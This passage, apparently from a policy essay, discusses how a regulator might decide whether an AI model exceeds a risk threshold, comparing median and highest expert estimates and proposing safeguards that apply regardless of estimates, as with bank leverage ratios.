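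Broad bands and published ranges reduce false precision, but someone still has to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the estimates for the grid attack range from level 3 to level 6 and the limit is 5, a rule based on the middle estimate allows the model, while a rule based on the highest blocks it. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using the highest well-justified estimate after the assessors have discussed their differences. This guards against underestimation but makes the result depend on team size, because the highest of ten estimates will usually be above the highest of three.

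A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring estimates without relying on them alone. Developers would have to publish their estimates and the range of disagreement, and some safeguards would apply whatever the estimate was, much as the leverage ratio applies to banks whatever their VaR. These safeguards would sometimes be stricter than the risk justified. They would matter most for harms like extinction, where a low estimate is almost impossible to check and an error could not be corrected afterwards.
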